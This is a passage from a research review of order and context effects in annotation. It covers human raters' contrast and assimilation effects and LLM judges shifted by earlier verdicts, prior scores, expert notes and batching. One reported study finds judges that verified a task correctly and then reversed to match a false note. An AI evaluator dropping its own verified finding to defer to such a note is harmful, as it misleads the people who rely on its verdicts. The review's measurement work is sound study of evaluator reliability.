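In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalysed labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They tested whether a worker's previous label helped predict the next one, after allowing for the correct answer. They took the correct answer from experts for most tasks, and from the average score of at least 15 workers for translations.

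Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. After Mathur and colleagues removed workers who gave every item the same label, the rest tended to alternate between labels. On an item that would otherwise split workers evenly, the estimates imply that repeating the previous label was about 5 percentage points less likely than switching in the sentence task and 13 points less likely in the event task. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy could both cause this, and the regression can't separate them because it leaves out the correct answer to the previous item.

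Translation scores shifted the other way, toward the previous score. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well a translation kept the meaning of the original. Among reliable workers, when the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next score was 0.03 standard deviations higher on average, compared with 0.19 among workers who had failed the quality checks. For the reliable workers, the link weakened from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last. That fits the idea that people need time to settle on how to use the scale. If tired workers were copying their last score, the link should have grown stronger.

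The figure of 0.03 is probably too low. All workers saw a batch in the same order, so any shift they shared is already in the average score used as the correct answer. Mathur and colleagues also compared the scores of translations that followed a high-scoring one with those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations for a single worker's scores and still 0.12 for the average of 15 workers. Because the order was random, this should have little effect on rankings of whole translation systems, but the score of any one translation remains biased.

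In a fourth task, reliable workers rated the emotions in news headlines, and there was no significant link between their consecutive scores. Six other ratings came between two ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened any carryover.

Annotators sometimes notice contrast effects in their own ratings. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator later said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This resembles the search for differences in Mussweiler's theory, but we can't tell from one person's recollection how large or common the effect was.

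### When every annotator sees the same order

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) examined whether labels changed over a session. They analysed 44,550 labels from 908 annotators, who judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The 3,000 tweets were split into random batches of 50, and 15 annotators labelled each batch. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive".

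The order within each batch was random but the same for all 15 annotators, so they all saw each tweet in the same slot and after the same tweet. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to measure fatigue, which would require comparing labels for the same tweet early and late in a session. They also can't measure contrast, which would require keeping a tweet's slot the same and changing what comes before it.

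The overall decline in positive labels across the batch is also consistent with either fatigue or contrast. Tired annotators may fall back on "no", which takes less thought. Annotators who have already read 40 nasty tweets may find the next one mild by comparison, even if they are wide awake. Beck and colleagues favour fatigue or boredom but say that their data can't test the causes.

The fixed order also makes the decline less certain than it appears. If several especially hateful tweets landed early by chance, all 15 annotators would reproduce that accident. The published standard errors match what we would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. If two annotators' labels for the same tweet have correlation r, the standard error should be larger by a factor of about

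√(1 + 14r).

Agreement figures for these labels suggest that r is roughly 0.3 for hate speech and 0.4 for offensive language, which makes the standard errors 2.3 and 2.6 times as large. Trends this steep would then occur by chance about one time in ten for hate speech and one time in thirty for offensive language.

Another comparison in the same data avoids this problem. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who collected the labels for *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned annotators to five versions of the task. In two versions, annotators judged all 50 tweets for either offensive language or hate speech, then went through them again for the other. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. The tweets were identical, so their arrangement can't explain the drop. Fatigue could, but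 so could having already read every tweet and answered the other question about it.

### Decline and stability over longer periods

The strongest signs of decline come from a project that lasted about two months. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

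Two of the three students also produced longer runs of identical labels, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. But run length also depends on how common each label is. If labels are independent and p_k is the share of label k, the average run in a long sequence is

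1 / (1 − Σp_k²).

The final corpus is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of 1.6 identical labels even if annotators paid full attention. A shift to 10%, 35% and 55% would raise that average to almost 1.8. The longer runs could therefore come from inattention or from a change in the mix of tweets.

Labelling speed was a poor predictor of agreement. The students took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and less than 9 by the sixth batch, but most of this speed-up came before agreement fell. The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time were in a similar state of mind, and that exams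 and deadlines later led them to work at different times.

Agreement may have fallen because the students stopped conferring rather than because they became careless. Three of them reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, and were probably working through the list together when they did. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could have talked.

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found much more stability. For three to nine months, they followed thousands of Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions about them or checked other workers' answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Checking also became about 25% faster. But 7% of those describing images and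 2% of those writing questions repeated generic phrases that fitted almost any picture.

Each task took about four minutes, and workers who were tired or bored could take a break or leave for good. The analysis of long-term workers therefore leaves out many of those whose performance was most likely to decline. This selection can be strong. In an experiment, Hata and colleagues told some workers that their work would be rejected if their accuracy on test questions fell below 96%. Of 267 such workers, 200 quit after dropping below that level. Those who stayed did not become measurably more accurate than workers with a 70% threshold.

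The Setswana students, by contrast, had to finish whole batches alongside their coursework. Their task was also less clear-cut. Whether a picture shows a zebra has a right answer, so a worker's standard has little room to drift. Three people judging whether a sarcastic political tweet is negative or neutral can each shift their standard in a different direction, which lowers agreement even if they all read carefully. The projects differ in both freedom to stop and clarity of task, so we can't tell which matters more. Freedom to stop is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Swedish nurses worked fixed shifts and showed no sign of decision fatigue either.

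A stable average can also hide large changes in individual annotators. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines annotators who each labelled 200 images in one session, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these examples because the annotators' performance changed, so they don't show how common such changes are.

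Annotators' judgements sometimes shift between sessions rather than within them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrases in research papers that annoyed them. One annotator's share of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The share was flat within each batch. If fatigue had built up over a session, the share would have changed steadily within each batch.

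### Direct evidence on AI outputs

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the largest study of people judging chatbots, examines how their standard changed over months. It covers 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. On this public website, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. Voters see two answers, so these aren't standalone judgments, but voters who choose "both are bad" are comparing the answers with a standard rather than with each other.

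For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In the 14 pairs that users judged often both early and late, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise. Newcomers also became harsher, with the share among first recorded votes rising by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024.

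Average model quality on the site rose steadily over the same period, so people may have been judging old models by the standard of newer ones. The range-frequency model would predict this if the range included every chatbot a person had used. However, the prompts and answers changed over time even though the models didn't, and harder prompts would also produce more bad answers. Controlling for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the trend, which makes this explanation less likely. Chen, Zheng and Zhu can't tell whether voters raised their standards or became better at spotting mistakes.

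They found no contrast effect from one vote to the next. When the better model in a user's previous comparison was rated 100 points higher, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09), whereas a contrast effect would have raised it. However, a model's rating is only a rough guide to how good its last answer looked, since strong models sometimes give poor answers and weak ones do well on easy prompts. The previous vote may also have been days earlier. For both reasons, a real effect of the last answer could look much smaller in this test.

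*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) came closer to standalone scoring. In it, 63 researchers rated seven research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas on each occasion came from an AI system, and the seventh was the same human-written idea both times. The two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither its position nor the average quality of the ideas before it had a significant effect. But the repeated idea received only 126 scores, too few to rule out the small effects found in larger annotation studies.

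Numbers on the screen can have a clearer influence. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) reports that people who saw an example value gave ratings closer to it, and were generally more consistent, than people who did not. Consistency is weak evidence of good judgment, because a misleading number can make everyone consistent. The example value wasn't a rating of a previous answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people's ratings shift towards the last score.

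The evidence on judgments of harm is even less specific about order. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of human judgments collected for research on aligning AI with human values. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a verdict can depend on which raters are included, but not that order made the removed raters inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes.

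One reason for the gap is that datasets of human preferences usually don't record what raters saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). Projects that plan for order effects may try to spread them out rather than measure them. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant scored 620 chatbot answers, at most 60 per session, in an order that balanced the models and questions.

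None of these studies showed different raters the same chatbot answers in different orders and measured how standalone scores for helpfulness or harm changed. There is good direct evidence that raters' standards drift, at least among the public on Chatbot Arena. The claims that a bad answer raises the next answer's score, and that three passes make a fail more likely, rest on studies of tweets, translations, interviews and asylum cases. We can reasonably expect similar effects in chatbot ratings, since those raters also make quick judgments with vague criteria. But the studies of other tasks found effects in different directions, so they give little basis for predicting whether a particular project will see contrast or assimilation.

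### What shifted labels do to trained models

The way labels are collected can change the models trained on them. Kern and colleagues trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on labels from each version of their tweet task. The tweets were the same, but the share that annotators labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across versions. When the copies classified new tweets, agreement between their predictions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language, where 1 is perfect agreement.

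Some of this disagreement would arise anyway, because each version had different annotators and training a model involves chance. Kern and colleagues varied the layout and the order of the questions, not the order of the tweets. Their experiment supports the general point that changing the annotation procedure affects the trained model, but it doesn't show how much an unlucky order of tweets would harm the model.

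*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) varied the order in which workers heard short clips from spoken monologues and rated the emotion in them. One group heard clips from different speakers in random order, and the other heard each monologue's clips in their original order. The second group's labels were closer to how the speakers said they had felt. But models given only one clip at a time predicted how positive the emotion was less accurately when trained on those labels, with a typical error of 1.20 points compared with 1.13. The labels reflected earlier clips that the models were not given. For how excited the speaker sounded, the error was smaller with the original-order labels (0.91 compared with 1.00), but that difference could be chance.

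A drifting standard creates a different problem for systems that learn from scores. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the researchers' first set of ratings, then used it to choose ideas for the second set. The second set appeared to improve on the first, but the improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in ratings of an idea included in both. This is a useful warning, but the correction is uncertain. The repeated idea gained 0.44 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with no general drift.

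The problem can also arise within minutes when people train an agent in real time. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who watched agents learn three simple games and continuously scored their behaviour from −1 to 1. After the person left, training continued with a reward model, which learns to predict human scores. Similar behaviour often received very different scores. Ji and Chen suggest that people praise an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to reach the goal.

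Suppose the score at time t is

f_t = r_t + c_t,

where r_t is the quality of the behaviour and c_t is the scorer's leniency at that moment. If the agent improves by 0.3 while leniency falls by 0.3, the scores stay the same and a reward model learns that the better behaviour is worth no more than the worse. For two moments close together, c_t hardly changes, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects quality. Ji and Chen therefore turned the scores into comparisons between behaviours within the same five seconds.

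When the human feedback was high quality, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the raw scores. This would make sense if the scorer's standard drifted, but it doesn't prove that it did. Ji and Chen's plots show that similar behaviour received different scores, but slow reactions or lapses of attention could also cause this. Their method also treats small differences in score as ties and turns every ten scores into 45 comparisons, and either change could help even if the scorer's standard stayed the same.

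## LLM judges that can see earlier verdicts or scores

An LLM judge's surroundings can affect it only through its context window, which is all the text it can use when it answers, because it doesn't get tired or bored and usually keeps no memory of earlier sessions. The window contains the instructions and the item, and may also contain the last ten items with their verdicts or the score that an earlier version of the item received.

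A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from the whole context window, including what it has just written. The verdict is one of those tokens, so the model in effect calculates

P(pass | instructions, item, everything else in the window).

This calculation does not mark the last part as irrelevant. Training may teach a model to ignore the last part, but finding out how well it does so requires a test.

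When an LLM judge gives several scores in one answer, those scores can affect one another. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four qualities at once. GPT-4's scores for coherence and for consistency with the article had a correlation of 0.98, while human experts' had a correlation of 0.32. The same pattern would appear if GPT-4 formed one general impression of each summary, so they also varied the order of the qualities. GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed slightly less with the experts' when they came last (a rank correlation of 0.37) than when they came first (0.40).

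An LLM judge usually sees earlier verdicts in one of two situations. If a project runs many items through one conversation, the judge sees the earlier verdicts on other items. If an item goes back for revision or passes from one judge to another, the judge may see an earlier score for the same item.

### A history of verdicts on other items

In the experiment described earlier, Temkit made 84,088 calls to twelve models, asking, for example, whether a piece of code was ready for production. Each of 63 items appeared ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each kind of conversation history. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, with verdicts that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

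The experiment's measure, the bias score, is

B = share of target verdicts after the history − share of target verdicts in a fresh conversation.

The target is "yes" after a mostly positive history and "no" after the other two kinds. If a judge passes the rice answer in 4 of 10 fresh runs and in 7 of 10 runs after a mostly positive history, B is +0.3. If it also passes the answer in 7 of 10 runs after a mostly negative history, the share of fails drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and B is −0.3. The two scores average to zero, even though the judge became more lenient by the same amount in both cases.

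The average bias score was −0.054. Temkit describes this as a shift of about five percentage points towards the history, but the score is defined so that a negative value means a shift away from the target verdict. The results for each kind of history are easier to interpret.

| Verdicts in the history | Target | Bias score | Implied change in "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "No" | −0.113 | +11 points |
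| Evenly split | "No" | −0.101 | +10 points |
| 90% "yes" | "Yes" | +0.053 | +5 points |

On these figures, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and mostly negative histories had the largest effect. The raw counts that Temkit reports for a few extreme cases fit this pattern. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected an angry demand for a refund in all ten fresh runs and accepted it in all ten runs after a mostly negative history. The model's probability of answering "yes" to the code questions also rose after both positive and negative histories. If the definition matches the calculation, judges said "yes" about 6 points less often after a mostly positive history than after a mostly negative one. This difference would be in the direction of contrast, the opposite of what the paper's abstract reports.

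This reading also weakens Temkit's conclusion that negative verdicts have a stronger pull. That conclusion is based on the average shift, ignoring direction, which was 16.9 points after negative histories and 11.1 after positive ones. If any history raised the share of "yes" verdicts by about 8 points, and contrast added 3 points after negative histories and subtracted 3 after positive ones, negative histories would produce the larger shift even if negative verdicts had no special influence.

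The general move towards "yes" seems to depend mainly on seeing other judged items. In code review, seeing 50 verdicts split evenly between "yes" and "no" lowered the share of "no" by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Seeing 50 trivia questions with answers lowered it by only 5 and 18 points. This could be because the judged items set a scale. A model that sees one piece of code has to guess how good code must be to count as "ready for production", and earlier examples may suggest a lower standard.

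The shift was about the same after 5 exchanges as after 50. Temkit also placed five negative exchanges at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-exchange history that was otherwise evenly split. The "no" share fell by 36 to 39 points in each case, but evenly split histories alone lowered it by an average of 37.5 points for the same two models on the same items. The five negative exchanges may therefore have added nothing.

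As mentioned earlier, the bias was larger for uncertain items. The average bias score was −0.135 (0.36 standard deviations) for the items with the most mixed verdicts in fresh conversations and −0.041 (0.15 standard deviations) for those that always got the same verdict. GPT-5.2 shifted less on average (−0.038) than the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano (−0.120).

The analysis leaves out the about 7% of responses that contained no clear "yes" or "no". Most of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often answered that it depends. Temkit tested how much the missing answers could change the overall effect of −0.17 standard deviations. It became −0.03 when every missing answer was assumed to work against the effect and −0.32 when every one was assumed to work in its favour. Neither extreme is likely, but the size of the effect is less certain than one would expect from the large number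 of calls.

### Separating earlier items from their verdicts

The verdicts in those histories were accurate, so positive histories also contained better items. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the items and the verdicts separately in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. Their judges applied written rules to 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like. With each request, the judge saw three nearly identical past cases.

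In one request, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Some of the past cases clearly deserved a refund, such as a winter stay with no hot water at all, and others clearly didn't, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The researchers showed the same cases marked as approved, marked as denied or with no decision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 51.5% of requests without past cases and the following shares with them.

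| Decision shown for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised approvals by 39 points on average, an assimilation to the earlier verdicts. Replacing weak past cases with strong ones, with no decisions shown, lowered approvals by 24 points, a contrast with the earlier cases. An accurate history combines the two effects, which almost cancelled out. Approvals were 40.0% after strong cases marked as approved and 32.1% after weak cases marked as denied. A study that uses only accurate histories can therefore find a small shift in either direction even when the earlier cases and their verdicts both strongly influence the judge.

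Recorded decisions had less influence on the larger models. The effect was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while Yao and colleagues detected no pull towards the recorded decisions in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. All six models showed contrast with the facts of the past cases, by 13 to 41 points, and the larger models were no better at ignoring those facts.

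The contrast may be a form of inference. A model that sees a case with no hot water at all may conclude that having only ten minutes of hot water is a minor inconvenience, which the rules exclude. Whether or not the model is making an inference, the same request gets a different decision because of the cases shown with it.

Near-copies are rare in an ordinary queue. When the past cases came from a different request under the same policy, the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek fell from 40 points to 6, a remainder that could be chance, while the contrast effect fell only from 30 points to 17. Contrast may therefore be the stronger effect when the earlier items are less similar, which fits the direction implied by Temkit's figures. The sizes may not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers chose requests that were borderline for DeepSeek. The direction can also differ when items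 are listed together in one prompt, as in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), because the judge then sees every item before it scores the first.

### An earlier score for the same item

Anchoring happens when a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found this effect in models answering questions that came with a high or low numerical hint. A model can also stick to its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that received advice changed their first answer 17% of the time when they could see that answer and 33% of the time when they couldn't.

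Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how earlier scores affect LLM judges in a setting close to everyday evaluation. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second condition also described the text as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

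| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The table compares the third condition with the first. Scores fell for seven of the eight models by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B. Acceptance rose for that model and for Llama 3.3 70B, but neither rise is distinguishable from zero. Gemma lost more acceptances than Llama 3.2 3B despite a much smaller drop in scores, presumably because more of Gemma's scores were close to the pass mark. Code review was the least affected task, with an average change of −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for summaries,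 creative writing and factual answers.

The third prompt added more than a score, so the table doesn't show the effect of the score alone. The attempt number and the knowledge that the text had already failed could also have lowered scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the score's effect would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.

Whether the score follows the number offers another clue. If a judge would give q on its own and moves a fraction w of the way towards the earlier score a, the result is

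s = (1 − w)q + wa.

GPT-4.1 gave one summary an average score of 4.25 without the metadata and 3.82 when it saw prior scores that averaged 2.48. If the new score is a weighted average of the prior score and the score without metadata, the prior score's weight, w, is (4.25 − 3.82)/(4.25 − 2.48), or 0.24. Each extra point in the prior score should then have raised the new score by 0.24. The actual increase was 0.27, close to the prediction.

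The effect seemed to be different for a creative text. GPT-4.1's average score dropped from 5.00 to 4.36, and the chance that the score's first digit was 4 didn't depend on whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that the presence of the metadata matters more than the number in it. But an average of 4.36 means that many scores had decimals, which aren't captured by an analysis of the first digit.

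### Earlier verdicts that are wrong

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing campaigns. People had sorted the messages into three classes, and an older classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it judged the messages alone, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label as metadata.

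The other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, came with a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without the metadata. The full set of 441 messages was hard for GPT-4.1, which got only 49% right even without the metadata. A judge that is more certain of its verdicts might be less swayed by wrong labels.

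Judges that can check the facts can still be swayed by someone else's verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can run code or query a database to see whether an AI agent has completed its task. Before some evaluations, the judge read a note claiming that an expert had reached the opposite of the verdict the judge gave without the note. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because each verdict was a majority of three runs and two such majorities can differ by chance.

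In 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. Notes had more influence when they were worded more confidently or came from a more authoritative source. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

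### Warnings and reasoning aloud

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to disregard earlier verdicts. Another is to have it write out its reasoning before scoring, in the hope that it will rely on the evidence it has just set out.

| Test | No remedy | Warning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek, public policies | 39 points | 22 or 29 points, depending on the wording | |
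| Yao and colleagues: the same effect, fictional policies | 55 points | | 38 points |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues: change in GPT-4.1's score for one summary | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.63 |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues: fall in GPT-4.1's accuracy on 219 messages | 7.8 points | 0.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Brown and colleagues: correct verdicts that the note overturned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 5% | |

Warnings worked well for the messages and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly for DeepSeek and not at all for the summary. With the summary, the warning did stop GPT-4.1's score from rising and falling with the prior score, but the score was still 0.46 lower with the metadata than without it. The warning raised GPT-4.1's score both with the metadata, from 3.82 to 4.04, and without it, from 4.25 to 4.50. The first increase could look like a partial recovery in a test that didn't also try the warning without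 metadata.

The results for reasoning are also mixed. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that no remedy removed anchoring in general questions, but reasoning helped most. For the summary, reasoning increased the shift by about half, though this was tested on only one text and one model. For the messages, the apparent improvement from 7.8 to 5.5 points could easily be chance, and reasoning lowered accuracy even without the metadata, from 76.3% to 68.0%. However, when GPT-4.1 was shown the classifier's wrong labels, reasoning doubled the share it corrected, from 11.3% to 22.5%.

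Reasoning before scoring may not stop an earlier verdict from influencing a judge, because the judge writes its reasoning with that verdict in its context window. The verdict can bias every sentence of the analysis, and the final score depends on the analysis. A reader may not be able to detect this bias. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels that gave an answer's source or date changed judges' verdicts, but the judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels.

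A warning can also make a judge ignore earlier verdicts that are right. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's own verdict was wrong, the note in the experiment by Brown and colleagues corrected it 30% of the time without a warning and 12% with one. The warning therefore saved 13 of every 100 correct verdicts and lost 18 of every 100 possible corrections. If the judge is right in a share c of the cases where a note contradicts it, the warning improves accuracy when

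0.13c > 0.18(1 − c),

which means when c is above 58%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

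## LLM judges that grade many items in one prompt

Batching, or grading several items in one prompt, saves money. Suppose a rubric is 500 tokens long and a comment is 60. Grading one comment on its own uses 560 input tokens, but in a batch of 25, the comments share the rubric and each uses 80. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study of text annotation in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for most current models.

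The judge normally reads all the texts first and then writes its verdicts in order. By the time it writes the twelfth of 25 verdicts, it has read the other 24 texts and written 11 verdicts, all of which can affect the twelfth.

### How often a new batch changes a decision

Xie and Alanwar tested this on three tasks with 2,000 items each. Judges rated the harm of social-media comments on five levels, graded students' short answers to science questions, and predicted reviews' star ratings from their text. A cut-off on each scale turned scores into decisions. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly arranged into batches three times. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters repeated the first two tasks.

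Verdicts can also change for trivial reasons, so the researchers used baselines in which they renamed the items' labels in the prompt, reworded the instruction, or ran the same prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise. The table compares the largest of these effects with the effect of a new random batch.

| Decisions that changed | Harm | Short answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 billion parameters, new batch | 13–16% | 11–22% | 3–4% |
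| 4–9 billion parameters, largest baseline | 4–7% | 4–8% | 1–2% |
| 14–32 billion parameters, new batch | 8–15% | 6–11% | Not tested |
| 14–32 billion parameters, largest baseline | 3–6% | 2–5% | Not tested |

In one case, a student had to explain how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone and in one random batch, but only partially correct in two other random batches, with probabilities of 100% and 85%.

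Verdicts flip less often on items that a judge grades with high confidence when they are presented alone, but some still flip. On harm and short answers, verdicts flipped between two batches for 14–38% of the low-confidence items and 6–21% of the high-confidence ones.

Star ratings were more stable because a review's text usually makes its rating clear. The written rating still changed for 16–21% of reviews, but at least three-quarters of these changes stayed on the same side of the cut-off, such as from two stars to three.

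Smaller batches and larger models reduce the effect of batching but don't remove it. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from the verdict on the item alone, compared with 12–23% with fifty. Batching changed 24.0% of decisions for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 12.8% for the one with 8 billion, while renaming the labels changed 24.2% and 1.1%. A judge that gives the same verdict when labels are renamed may therefore still be sensitive to the other items in the prompt.

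These nine models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but Xie and Alanwar found the same problem in a closed model that moderates Chinese video comments. Putting 16 comments in a prompt instead of one changed 9–11% of its decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed less than 2%. Grouping the comments by topic at the same batch size changed 7–9%, so sorting a queue can affect who gets moderated.

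### Why accuracy hides the flips

Batching hardly changed agreement with human labels. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen positive item (for example, a comment that people consider hateful) above a randomly chosen negative one. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010 on harm and short answers.

Accuracy can stay the same because new errors replace old ones. Let e_A and e_B be the error rates in two batches, and e_AB the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both. Then

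flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

A judge that is 75% accurate in both batches can have a flip rate anywhere from zero, if its errors fall on the same items, to 50%, if they fall on entirely different ones.

AUROC is also insensitive to small context effects. In the threshold model from the first section, the share of decisions that flip grows with the square root of the variance that context contributes, but the loss of AUROC is roughly proportional to the variance itself. If a judge's scores have an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over many batches, and the batch contributes 10% of the variance among items with the same label, AUROC in any single batch is about 0.79. With the cut-off halfway between the average scores of positive and negative items, two random batches would still disagree on about 12% of decisions.

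AUROC also depends only on how the judge ranks items, so it can stay the same when the judge flags more or fewer of them. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% in batches. GLM-4 flagged 48% both ways. In an earlier sample of comments that targeted a racial group, Gemma-4 flagged 58% alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 49% alone and 55% in batches.

Batching raised the larger models' AUROC on harm by 0.011 to 0.057, because they gave many comments the same level when grading them one at a time, and ties lower AUROC. A validation test could therefore favour batching, even though putting the comments in a new batch changed 8–15% of these models' decisions.

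### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes an item's position, the order of the other items, and which other items are in the batch. Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of these changes by redrawing some and keeping the rest fixed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on harm.

| What changes | Order of the others | Slot | Membership | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
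| The others move around the item | New | Same | Same | 9.3% |
| The whole batch is in a new order | New | New | Same | 12.8% |
| The item gets new neighbours | New | Same | New | 13.0% |
| Everything | New | New | New | 14.9% |

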